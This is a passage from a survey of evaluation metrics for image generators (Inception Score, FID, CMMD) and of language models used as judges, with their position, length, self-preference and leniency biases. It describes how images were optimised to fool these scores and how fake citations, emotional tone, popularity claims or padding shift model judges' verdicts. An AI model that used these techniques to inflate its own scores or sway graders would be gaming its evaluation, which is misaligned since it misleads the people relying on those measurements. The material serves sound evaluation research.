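Barratt and Sharma accepted that the Inception Score often correlates with human judgment but showed that images much worse than real photographs can score higher. They calculated scores of about 63 to 66 for 50,000 real ImageNet photographs, depending on the version of the classifier. They then took images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class, covering all 1,000 classes in turn. The adjusted images looked no more natural but scored 900. Images made the same way from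 random pixels scored 986. Salimans and colleagues had warned that optimising the score directly would have this effect and had recommended it only as a "rough guide". Barratt and Sharma add that researchers also optimise it indirectly when they use it to choose between models or decide when to stop training.

The score is also hard to interpret for images unlike those in ImageNet. When Barratt and Sharma ran the classifier on real CIFAR-10 images, its ten most common classes included moving vans, milk cans and hartebeest (a kind of antelope), none of which is a CIFAR-10 category. The average uncertainty of its predictions was 4.7 bits, compared with 2.0 bits for the ImageNet photographs it was built for and 6.5 bits for random pixels. Its uncertainty on CIFAR-10 was therefore closer to its uncertainty on noise than on ImageNet, even though Salimans and colleagues had first validated the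 score on CIFAR-10.

The score depends even on which implementation of the classifier is used. Two implementations of Inception v3 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (77.2% and 77.7%) gave the same CIFAR-10 images scores of 9.7 and 10.9. Barratt and Sharma point out that differences this large could account for published claims that one generator had beaten another.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

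The Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which became the standard score for image generators. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run a set of real images and about 50,000 generated ones through Inception v3.
2. For each image, record the 2,048 numbers in the last layer before the classification. These numbers are the image's features.
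3. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features, separately for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$). The covariance records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
4. Treat both sets as normal distributions and calculate the squared Fréchet distance between them:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big).$$

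Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better, and the value is 0 only when the two means match and the two covariances match.

With a single feature, each covariance matrix is just a variance $\sigma^2$. The trace term becomes $\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2-2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, so

$$\mathrm{FID}=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The distance is $0.25+0.25=0.5$. It would also be 0.5 if the generated images had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, so you can't tell from the distance whether a generator's output is too varied or too uniform.

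Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities in six ways. They added two kinds of noise, blurred the images, covered parts with black rectangles, twisted parts into swirls, and replaced some of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of each kind of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or fell. They described FID's behavior as consistent with human judgment. But they ordered the images by amount of damage rather than by people's ratings, so the test supports using FID to detect obvious faults more than to rank good generators.

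### Different images with the same mean and covariance

Heusel and colleagues compared only the means and covariances of the two distributions, "for practical reasons", so the distance can be 0 even when the distributions differ. For example, a fair coin whose sides have the values +1 and −1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as a standard normal variable, so the distance between them is 0. Yet the coin never gives a value near 0, while a standard normal variable falls within 0.5 of it about 38% of the time. If the feature were the age of a face on a standardised scale, the coin would represent a generator that drew faces of only two ages, one young and one old.

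In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) proves that, for any number of features, every distribution with finite variances that aren't all zero has the same mean and covariance as some different distribution, so the FID between the two is 0. If the original distribution isn't normal, the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance is an example. If it is normal, Chen replaces the variation along each of its main axes with an independent coin flip between two values, scaled to have the same spread.

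Chen also produced actual images that exploit the blind spot. Chen started with 512 noise images of 64 × 64 pixels and adjusted the pixels until the mean and covariance of the images' features were close to those of a reference set from ImageNet. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a separate set of real ImageNet photographs. With CIFAR-10, the FID was 31.1 for the unrecognisable images and 76.0 for the real ones.

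The size of these gaps partly reflects the small samples. The covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, which can't be estimated accurately from 512 images, so two sets of real photographs differ a great deal by chance. The optimised images had an advantage because they matched the random peculiarities of one reference set. A larger sample would shrink this advantage, but FID still couldn't distinguish distributions with the same mean and covariance. Chen also compared real CIFAR-10 features with an artificial two-peaked distribution with the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 examples, FID was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for real ones, and with 25,000 it was 2.00 and 1.99.

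An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such images by accident. The experiment matters more when someone selects images by FID or trains a generator directly to lower it, because a lower score may then not mean better pictures.

### Dependence on ImageNet classes

A more common problem is what the features represent. They are only one layer away from the scores for the ImageNet classes, so the classifier's training did nothing to make them represent information that doesn't help distinguish those classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped the effect on individual images by adding one image to a set of 49,999 and calculating which regions of that image most influenced FID.

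For generated faces, these regions were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the classifier responds to things such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. For pictures of cats, which ImageNet divides into several classes, the influential regions matched the subject much better, although background objects such as washbasins still had some influence.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tried to lower FID without improving any image. They used the classifier to find the most likely class of each of 50,000 real images, then selected generated images so that each class was as common among them as among the real images. FID fell by 8–11% on five datasets, for example from 5.30 to 4.70 for faces. The distance fell by only 0.3–2.1% when computed with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It should also have fallen clearly with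 these features if the selected sets really were better because their mix of objects was closer to the real one.

The same dependence can distort comparisons between generators nobody has tried to manipulate. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues examined a version of FastGAN whose discriminator had been pretrained on ImageNet. This FastGAN's FID was comparable to that of StyleGAN2, another GAN, but human evaluators judged its images worse. Part of its good score came from ImageNet features that reached the generator through the discriminator.

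### Comparisons with human raters

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) made the largest of the comparisons with people in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models, each trained on one of four datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether individual images were real or generated, giving 207,000 responses in total. The human standard was the error rate, the share of images that participants classified wrongly. A higher rate means that a model's images are more realistic.

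Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between the error rate and any common score based on Inception features. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in steps, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and tied with GANs on faces, but GANs often had better FIDs. Choosing between the two types by FID would therefore tend to favor the less realistic images, even on ImageNet, where the classifier should be most reliable.

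FID also rewards variety, which people can't judge from one picture, so GANs might have scored better because their images were more varied. Stein and colleagues tested this by measuring the variety of images within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN had a better FID than most diffusion models, but the variety of its images was further from that of the real ones. They also checked whether participants were mistaking unusual photographs for fakes and found that they weren't. The most plausible explanation is therefore that the Inception features miss much of what makes an image look real.

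Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, in *Rethinking FID*, compared two versions of Muse, a model that generates images from written prompts and refines them in steps. One version ran all its steps, and the other stopped early, which deliberately lowered the quality. Three raters saw each pair of images, made from the same prompt and the same random numbers, and chose the one that looked better. Over 1,633 prompts, the results were:

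| | Full version | Stopped early | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% | full |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 | stopped early |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 | full |

Jayasumana and colleagues propose CMMD as a replacement for FID. Their raters agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99, so noise in the human ratings can't explain why they contradict FID. But the experiment doesn't show how often FID is wrong, because it covers one pair of versions of one model, and FID scored every early-stopped version as better than the full one. The two measurements also used different prompts. The raters judged images generated from a collection of prompts designed to test text-to-image models, while FID used captions from COCO, a standard set of photographs.

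In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement between FID and human judgments of faces. They showed 20 participants 720 real photographs and 720 faces generated by a single GAN at 24 stages of its training, with FIDs from 20.8 down to 4.7. Participants saw each face for 350 milliseconds and decided whether it was real. Each additional point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" verdict by about 27%. Individual judgments varied a great deal, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.30, but the average followed FID.

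This design favoured FID because Nierula and colleagues kept only training stages at which FID had improved. Any score that improved during training would have shown a similar trend. The result supports using FID to follow one model's progress over a wide range of quality, but not to rank different kinds of model. Even using FID within one model isn't always safe, since both versions in the Muse comparison came from the same model.

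Nierula and colleagues also inspected the faces on which people and FID disagreed. Some faces from stages with a low FID looked fake because of badly drawn glasses or unnatural skin, while well-drawn glasses made some faces from stages with a higher FID look real. The researchers attribute this to details that the Inception features miss. Any score for a whole set would produce some of this disagreement, because even a good set can contain a few bad faces. Glasses and skin came up repeatedly, which suggests a more systematic cause, but testing this directly would require comparing whole sets that differ only in those details.

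### What FID does well

Calculating FID takes very little time compared with running experiments like these. Based on timings that Jayasumana and colleagues report for a TPU, a specialised processor, extracting the features of 30,000 images and calculating the distance would take about nine seconds, excluding image generation. The same images and software also give the same number each time, whereas people's verdicts can change with practice. Laboratories do have to agree on the details, however. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that FID changes with the number of images, the copy of the classifier and even the resizing method, and Jayasumana and colleagues found that a reliable value needed more than 20,000 images.

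FID can also detect missing variety, which a person looking at one image at a time can't. Chen removed two of the ten classes from CIFAR-10 and compared samples of 200 images from the remaining classes with samples from the full dataset. FID detected the change in 93% of trials, more than any of the seven other methods tested. In another test, Chen used a setting that makes StyleGAN2 produce more typical and less varied faces. As the setting increased over four levels, FID rose from 6.0 to 7.0, 22.1 and 57.9. A rater who judged only realism might have preferred the less varied faces.

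This strength also depends on sample size. The StyleGAN2 test used 5,000 images per set, but when Chen shrank the spread of features in samples of 200, FID identified the more severe of two reductions only 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

FID is also unevenly sensitive to damage. Jayasumana and colleagues encoded images as sequences of codes, replaced each code at random with a probability of 20%, and decoded the result. The damage was easy to see, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. These distortions can change the structure of an image without producing simple pixel noise, unlike the blur and black rectangles in the original tests. A sharp rise in FID is therefore a good reason to look for a fault, but a small fall is weak evidence that the images have improved.

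### Other features and distances

Replacements for FID change the features, the distance or both. Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet distance but took the features from DINOv2, a network trained without class labels on a large and varied collection of images. The new distances correlated well with human error rates and no longer favoured GANs over diffusion models. Since the formula was the same, this is good evidence that the Inception features had caused much of the disagreement. Changing the features doesn't remove the blind spot that Chen proved, which exists for any features if the distance depends only on their mean and covariance.

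CMMD changes both parts. It uses CLIP features and a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares individual images instead of summaries. Let $x,x'$ be the features of two randomly chosen real images and $y,y'$ those of two generated images. The squared distance is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

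The function $k$ measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as the features move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$. The distance is large when images resemble others from their own set more than they resemble images from the other set. Jayasumana and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 10 and multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

With $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.568 between two coin tosses, 0.577 between two normal values and 0.551 between a toss and a normal value. The squared distance between the coin and the normal variable is therefore $0.568+0.577-2(0.551)\approx 0.04$, whereas their FID is 0. The result depends on the choice of $k$. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an older alternative, uses a cubic polynomial, so it depends only on averages of powers up to the third. The coin and the normal variable agree on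 all of these, so the true KID between them is also 0.

These improvements don't guarantee better agreement with people. In *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared several scores with human ratings on two collections of images. AGIQA covers six generators, and HPDv3 covers nine generators and a set of real images. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the ratings, where 1 means both give the same order.

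| Score | AGIQA | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| KID | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| FID | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Fréchet distance with DINO features | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| CMMD | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Jia and colleagues' own score | 0.83 | 0.87 |

FID did better than CMMD on both collections and better than the DINO version on one. With so few generators, a small change in their order can change a correlation a lot, so we can't tell from the table which replacement is best. It does show that a metric that matches human ratings well in one comparison may not do so in another.

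The individual results also show how large FID's errors can be. On AGIQA, an early model, AttnGAN, had an FID of 77.7 and an average human rating of 0.99, while the much newer SD-XL had an FID of 78.5 and a rating of 3.30. FID scored the two almost equally, with AttnGAN slightly ahead. Some disagreement between FID and human ratings is legitimate, because FID measures only resemblance to the reference photographs, and people may prefer an attractive picture that doesn't resemble them.

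Jia and colleagues' score converts each image into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096, then compares how often codes and pairs of neighbouring codes occur in the two sets. The codes come from a network trained to reconstruct images, so they have to preserve visual details that a classifier can discard. Chen proposes ZID, a score that combines several measures of similarity between images and can indicate whether a generator's output is too varied or too uniform. The noise images scored 17.2 and the real ones 0.86, where lower is better. Chen tested ZID against known changes to image sets, not human ratings. Both scores still need comparisons by researchers who didn't design them.

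### Scoring one image at a time

A score for a whole set of images doesn't help in deciding which ones to keep. In *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality*, Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a model to assess single images. They collected human labels of "real" or "fake" for faces generated by two GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN. At seven layers of Inception v3, they measured the distance between each face's features and those of a reference set, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the human label from the seven distances.

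The model correctly predicted 65.0% of the verdicts on ProGAN faces and 66.4% on StyleGAN faces when it had trained on the same GAN. Human raters agreed with one another 65.5% and 58.9% of the time, so Kolchinski and colleagues describe its accuracy as matching human agreement. This is easy to achieve for StyleGAN because about 62% of the verdicts on its faces were "real". A judge that always answered "real" would have been nearly as accurate as the model and would also have exceeded human agreement. A better test compared the model's scores with the average of five verdicts on each face, which reduces the noise from individual raters. The correlation was about 0.45 for ProGAN and 0.3 for StyleGAN. Kolchinski and colleagues consider the model unready for use.

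Jia and colleagues avoided the need for human labels by damaging ImageNet photographs to different degrees and training a network to predict the amount of damage. Given pairs of images that people had compared, the network chose the one people preferred in 61–75% of cases, depending on the collection. The six other automatic judges they tested did worse.

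## Language models as graders and their known biases

The criteria for a good text depend on the question, so a judge trained for one fixed task, such as classifying photographs, is of little use for grading text. An evaluator can tell a language model in ordinary words what to look for, so the same model can grade travel writing, algebra and medical advice. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and were the first to study it systematically.

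"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared GPT-4's judgments with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 and the people judged the same pairs of answers, which came from six chatbots responding to 80 two-part questions written for the study. When both judges chose a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-quoted figure of over 80% agreement comes from this study.

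That figure comes from an early GPT-4 grading chatbots that are long obsolete. It also excludes ties, including every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time. Agreement rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100% when one was far better.

### From prompt to ranking

A grading prompt contains instructions, the user's question and one or more answers. For pairwise comparisons, Zheng and colleagues told the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It was also told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model had to write a short comparison, then end with a code indicating that answer A was better, answer B was better or the two tied. A program can read the verdict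 from the code alone, and people can use the explanation to check it.

Alternatively, the judge can score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments when there are many generators. Comparing every pair among $n$ generators takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons per question, so 20 generators need 190 comparisons but only 20 scores. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences between answers and can shift when the judge model changes. Single scores are still the norm in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 49 studies relied mainly on them.

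Evaluators often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria, sometimes with points for each. They can also provide a reference answer, which helps most when a question has a definite answer that the judge might get wrong. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a customer buys five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45. GPT-4 found the correct total of \$280 when it solved the problem itself, but when it compared two chatbots' answers, \$115 and \$295, it listed the right three subtotals, added them incorrectly to get \$295 and declared that answer correct.

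GPT-4 graded pairs of chatbot answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. That number fell to 6 when the prompt included an instruction to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it included a solution that GPT-4 had written before seeing the chatbots' answers.

To compare generators, evaluators then combine the verdicts. The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a generator wins. Many leaderboards instead fit a rating $r$ to each generator, using the Elo system from chess or the closely related Bradley–Terry model. On the Elo scale, the ratings predict the chance that generator $i$ beats generator $j$:

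$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

An Elo lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The formula assumes that generators can be ranked from weakest to strongest. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons, the best-fitting ratings are equal and predict 50% for every pair, so they don't show that the judge's preferences are circular.

### One comparison in both orders

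Another example from Zheng and colleagues shows how a single pairwise verdict can go wrong. The chatbots GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan with a list of seven norms. GPT-4 compared the lists twice, with the order reversed the second time.

| Shown first | GPT-4's choice | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Answer A | It covers more topics, such as dress code and language |
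| Answer B | Answer B | It covers more topics, such as titles and eye contact |

Each explanation correctly describes something in the preferred list and would probably convince anyone who read only that one, but they can't both be right that the preferred list covers more.

Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, so this pair became a tie. If they had used only one order, one of the chatbots would have won because of the arbitrary order in which the answers were shown.

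### Which biases have shrunk

Other biases can be measured the same way, by changing something that shouldn't matter and counting how many verdicts change. Some verdicts change even when the judge receives an identical prompt twice, so a fair measure has to subtract those. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call the remainder the excess. When they swapped the order of the answers, Qwen3.8-27B changed 15% of its verdicts. It changed 9% when they repeated the prompt, so its excess was 6 percentage points.

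The same tests were run on two older judges and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each test used pairs of answers, one of which was already labelled as better. The table gives the excess in changed verdicts per 100.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
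| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Attribute the worse answer to a famous model | 10 | 6 | 1–6 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |

The new judges are affected much less than the older ones by answer order, popularity and famous names, and they no longer give padded answers higher scores. Tone affects them at least as much as it affects GPT-4o, and a citation on the better answer affects them more than it affects either older judge.

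Some of these reactions may be sensible. The citations were fake, and it may be right to distrust an implausible source. A language model wrote the emotional versions and may have made the answers less clear as well as angrier or sadder. The angry version of one arithmetic answer berates the reader for needing help, which many people would count against it. Lukassen and colleagues didn't collect human verdicts on the altered answers, so their tests can't separate a bias from a reasonable change in verdict.

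Old biases can also return when an evaluator switches to a cheaper judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. A typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. All eight reacted to the order of the answers, with an excess of 8 to 24 per 100. Two of the eight are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, these two changed 26 and 27 verdicts per 100, while the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B changed 6.

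Few evaluators test model graders for bias. In the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, 36 of the 49 studies reported no bias testing, and only three tested for order effects. The review also warns that people can deliberately manipulate model graders.

### Order of presentation

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three models for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showing each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. Renaming the assistants cut Claude-v1's preference for the first answer from 75% of pairs to 11%, so part of its bias came from the label "Assistant A" rather than the position.

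Newer models show much less position bias on average. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents. It found a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English, but almost none in models that reason at length before answering.

The bias still depends heavily on the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured biases from almost nothing to 19 percentage points across 21 judges, and found only a mild bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 on the questions from 2023. On a collection of summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which the same model's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. The model chose the second summary both times in 794 of these pairs and the first both times in only one.

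The direction of position bias can change even for the same model. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in most of its order-dependent verdicts, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. An evaluator therefore can't measure the bias in one setting and apply the same correction in every other.

The standard remedy for position bias is to have the model judge each pair in both orders. This doubles the number of calls, but at the prices Lukassen and colleagues report, a thousand judgments by a 2026 model cost between \$0.31 and \$7.28, far less than experts who need an hour for each comparison. Choosing the order at random requires no extra calls and balances the bias over many comparisons, although individual verdicts remain unreliable. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding three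 worked examples to the prompt, but each call cost four times as much, and they noted that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate.

Asking the judge twice, with the answers in swapped order, can lower accuracy. If the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, counting the pair as a tie discards a correct verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that position swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on a set of deliberately misleading answers.

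When a model's verdict changes with the order of the options, the model has often still found the real difference between them. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare sound research designs with versions that contained a planted flaw. The models often chose the sound design in only one of the two orders, frequently the one that showed it first. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in just one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that knew the flaw. For difficult comparisons like these, sending order-dependent pairs to a person may be better than recording them as ties.

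### Length

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Researchers can measure it by padding an answer without adding information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

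Researchers can also test for length bias by checking whether a judge's verdicts correlate with differences in length between ordinary answers. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested, so by this measure the bias has almost vanished. But the correlation can also be near zero if a judge rewards longer answers when they add information and penalises them when they add filler.

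Judge models differ in whether they prefer padded answers. In *Judging the Judges*, three of the five judges preferred them, one was close to neutral, and the Claude model slightly preferred the shorter versions. All five chose a complete answer over a shortened one in at least 88% of cases, so they could recognise useful length.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges they tested penalise padding. Padding only the worse answer would not have revealed this, because a judge that penalises padding would keep choosing the better answer and appear unbiased. The penalty becomes visible when the better answer is padded. Whether it is an error depends on the human standard, because redundant sentences make an answer less clear and would change some readers' preferences too. The prompt told the judges to ignore length, so that instruction is not enough to prevent the penalty.

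A stronger remedy is to compare answers of similar length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a version of a popular benchmark that matches the reference answer's length to that of the answer under test. This method requires reference answers of several lengths. It also hides some real differences in quality, because a longer answer may be better. The paper cites an analysis that attributes most of longer answers' advantage to the extra information they contain.

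### Preference for the judge's own text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly than the quality deserves. It is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and that Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. The study had too little data to determine whether the bias was real.

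Later studies compare the judge's verdicts with an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for instance, subtracts a "gold" score from the score the judge gives its own answer. This removes the credit for answers that really are better, but it doesn't distinguish bias from guessing. A judge that couldn't solve a question may also be unable to recognise the correct solution, so it may choose its own wrong answer by guessing and would choose anyone else's wrong answer just as often.

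Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer $o_J$ was worse than a competitor's answer $o_R$, and measured the probability $s(o_J,o_R)$ that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced $o_J$ with an answer $o_K$ from a different model that was also worse than $o_R$. Self-preference is the difference:

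$$\Delta s=s(o_J,o_R)-s(o_K,o_R).$$

If the judge is only guessing, the two probabilities should be about equal and the difference close to zero.

With the control applied to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets, about half of the results lost statistical significance. One Qwen model with seven billion parameters had voted for its own inferior answers to reading-comprehension questions 30% of the time, but it voted for other models' inferior answers even more often, so its apparently strong bias became a score of −6.5 percentage points after correction.

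After the correction, Google's Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points on a set of general requests. On the same requests, the corrected score was close to zero for the two smallest Qwen 2.5 models, but it rose to 4.9 points at seven billion parameters and 11.9 points at 32 billion. A panel of three other language models decided which answers were inferior on this dataset, so any preferences the panel shared could have affected these results.

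*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested for self-preference in medical answers by comparing the rank each model gave its own answer with the ranks other judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The effect persisted after the researchers accounted for answer order and for how generously each judge scored.

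Neither control can show whether a judge favours its own wording or its own beliefs. A model that wrote a mistaken answer will probably make the same mistake when it grades, so it may prefer that answer without recognising it as its own. *Beyond the Surface* identifies text style as another factor that affects self-preference, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A judge might therefore favour any text that resembles its own, including text from closely related models.

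*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference to the judges' preference for their own answers. Telling them reduced this self-preference by about 8%, though one might have expected it to increase. Removing the rubric didn't weaken self-preference.

A more reliable remedy is to leave out every verdict a judge gives on its own answers or those of closely related models. The evaluator then needs at least one other capable judge. If different judges grade different generators, the scores may not be comparable, because one judge may be stricter than another.

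### Leniency

A lenient judge passes too many bad outputs, and an evaluator needs separate error rates for good and bad outputs to detect this. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured both rates at the National University of Singapore. They collected 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students and had 14 language models explain the mistakes. All 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of these sets took an estimated 200 hours.

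Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which included incorrect suggestions and comments about code the student hadn't written. If such a judge screened feedback for a student, the student would still see more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

Overall accuracy hides this failure because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With 925 valid and 75 invalid pieces of feedback, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones gives about 907 correct verdicts, an accuracy of 90.7%. A judge that accepted everything would score 92.5%.

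The same judge labels 94.4% of the feedback valid, close to the true 92.5%. If a worse generator produced feedback that was only half valid, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its leniency would lead it to label 85.5% valid, making the estimate useless.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. With the mix above, its accuracy would be about 82%, below that of the judge that accepts everything. Choosing a judge by accuracy alone would therefore rule out the one that caught the most invalid feedback.

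Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 13 judge models in an earlier paper also titled *Judging the Judges* and found that they tended to be lenient. The size of the error varies with the task. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only about a tenth of the statements that were absent from the answer, but checking whether a short answer contains a statement is easier than working out whether advice would fix a program. Jain and colleagues tested models released up to 2025, so their figures may overstate the leniency of current judges.

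Reference answers make judges less lenient on questions with definite solutions, as the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues showed, but someone has to supply them, and a wrong reference can mislead the judge. For open-ended feedback, Jain and colleagues rejected an item if at least four of the 14 judges objected. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, but it requires 14 calls per item and some human labels to choose the threshold. Their other method uses human labels to estimate each judge's leniency and correct the average score, but it doesn't identify which items the judge wrongly accepted.

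### The grading scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score of 4 out of 5 means the same as 8 out of 10 or 80 out of 100, as it should. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on all three scales. Both groups could use fractions, so a longer scale didn't allow finer distinctions.

Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was measured with the intraclass correlation. An ordinary correlation can be perfect even if one grader always scores two points lower than the other, but such a gap lowers the intraclass correlation. A value of 1 means the scores are identical.

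| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall, but the 0–10 scale did best on the chatbot answers, which come from Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so a different sample could easily change which scale comes first. The type of task affected agreement far more than the scale did, and the combined figure of 0.853 is a poor guide to how well the models graded summaries or chatbot answers.

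The same model's scores also varied with the grading scale. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across scales. The average agreement was about 0.94 for sentence similarity but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, and for the small model Mistral 7B it was 0.48. Some of this variation may be random, because the models ran at a setting that allows their output to vary. Even so, scores from studies that used different scales aren't directly comparable.

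The simplest precaution is to use one scale throughout a study, which takes no extra work. Finding the best scale for a new task requires human scores on each candidate scale. This study used 5,400 human ratings to do so, although a smaller trial might be enough to rule out a poor scale.

### Verdicts that don't follow the rubric

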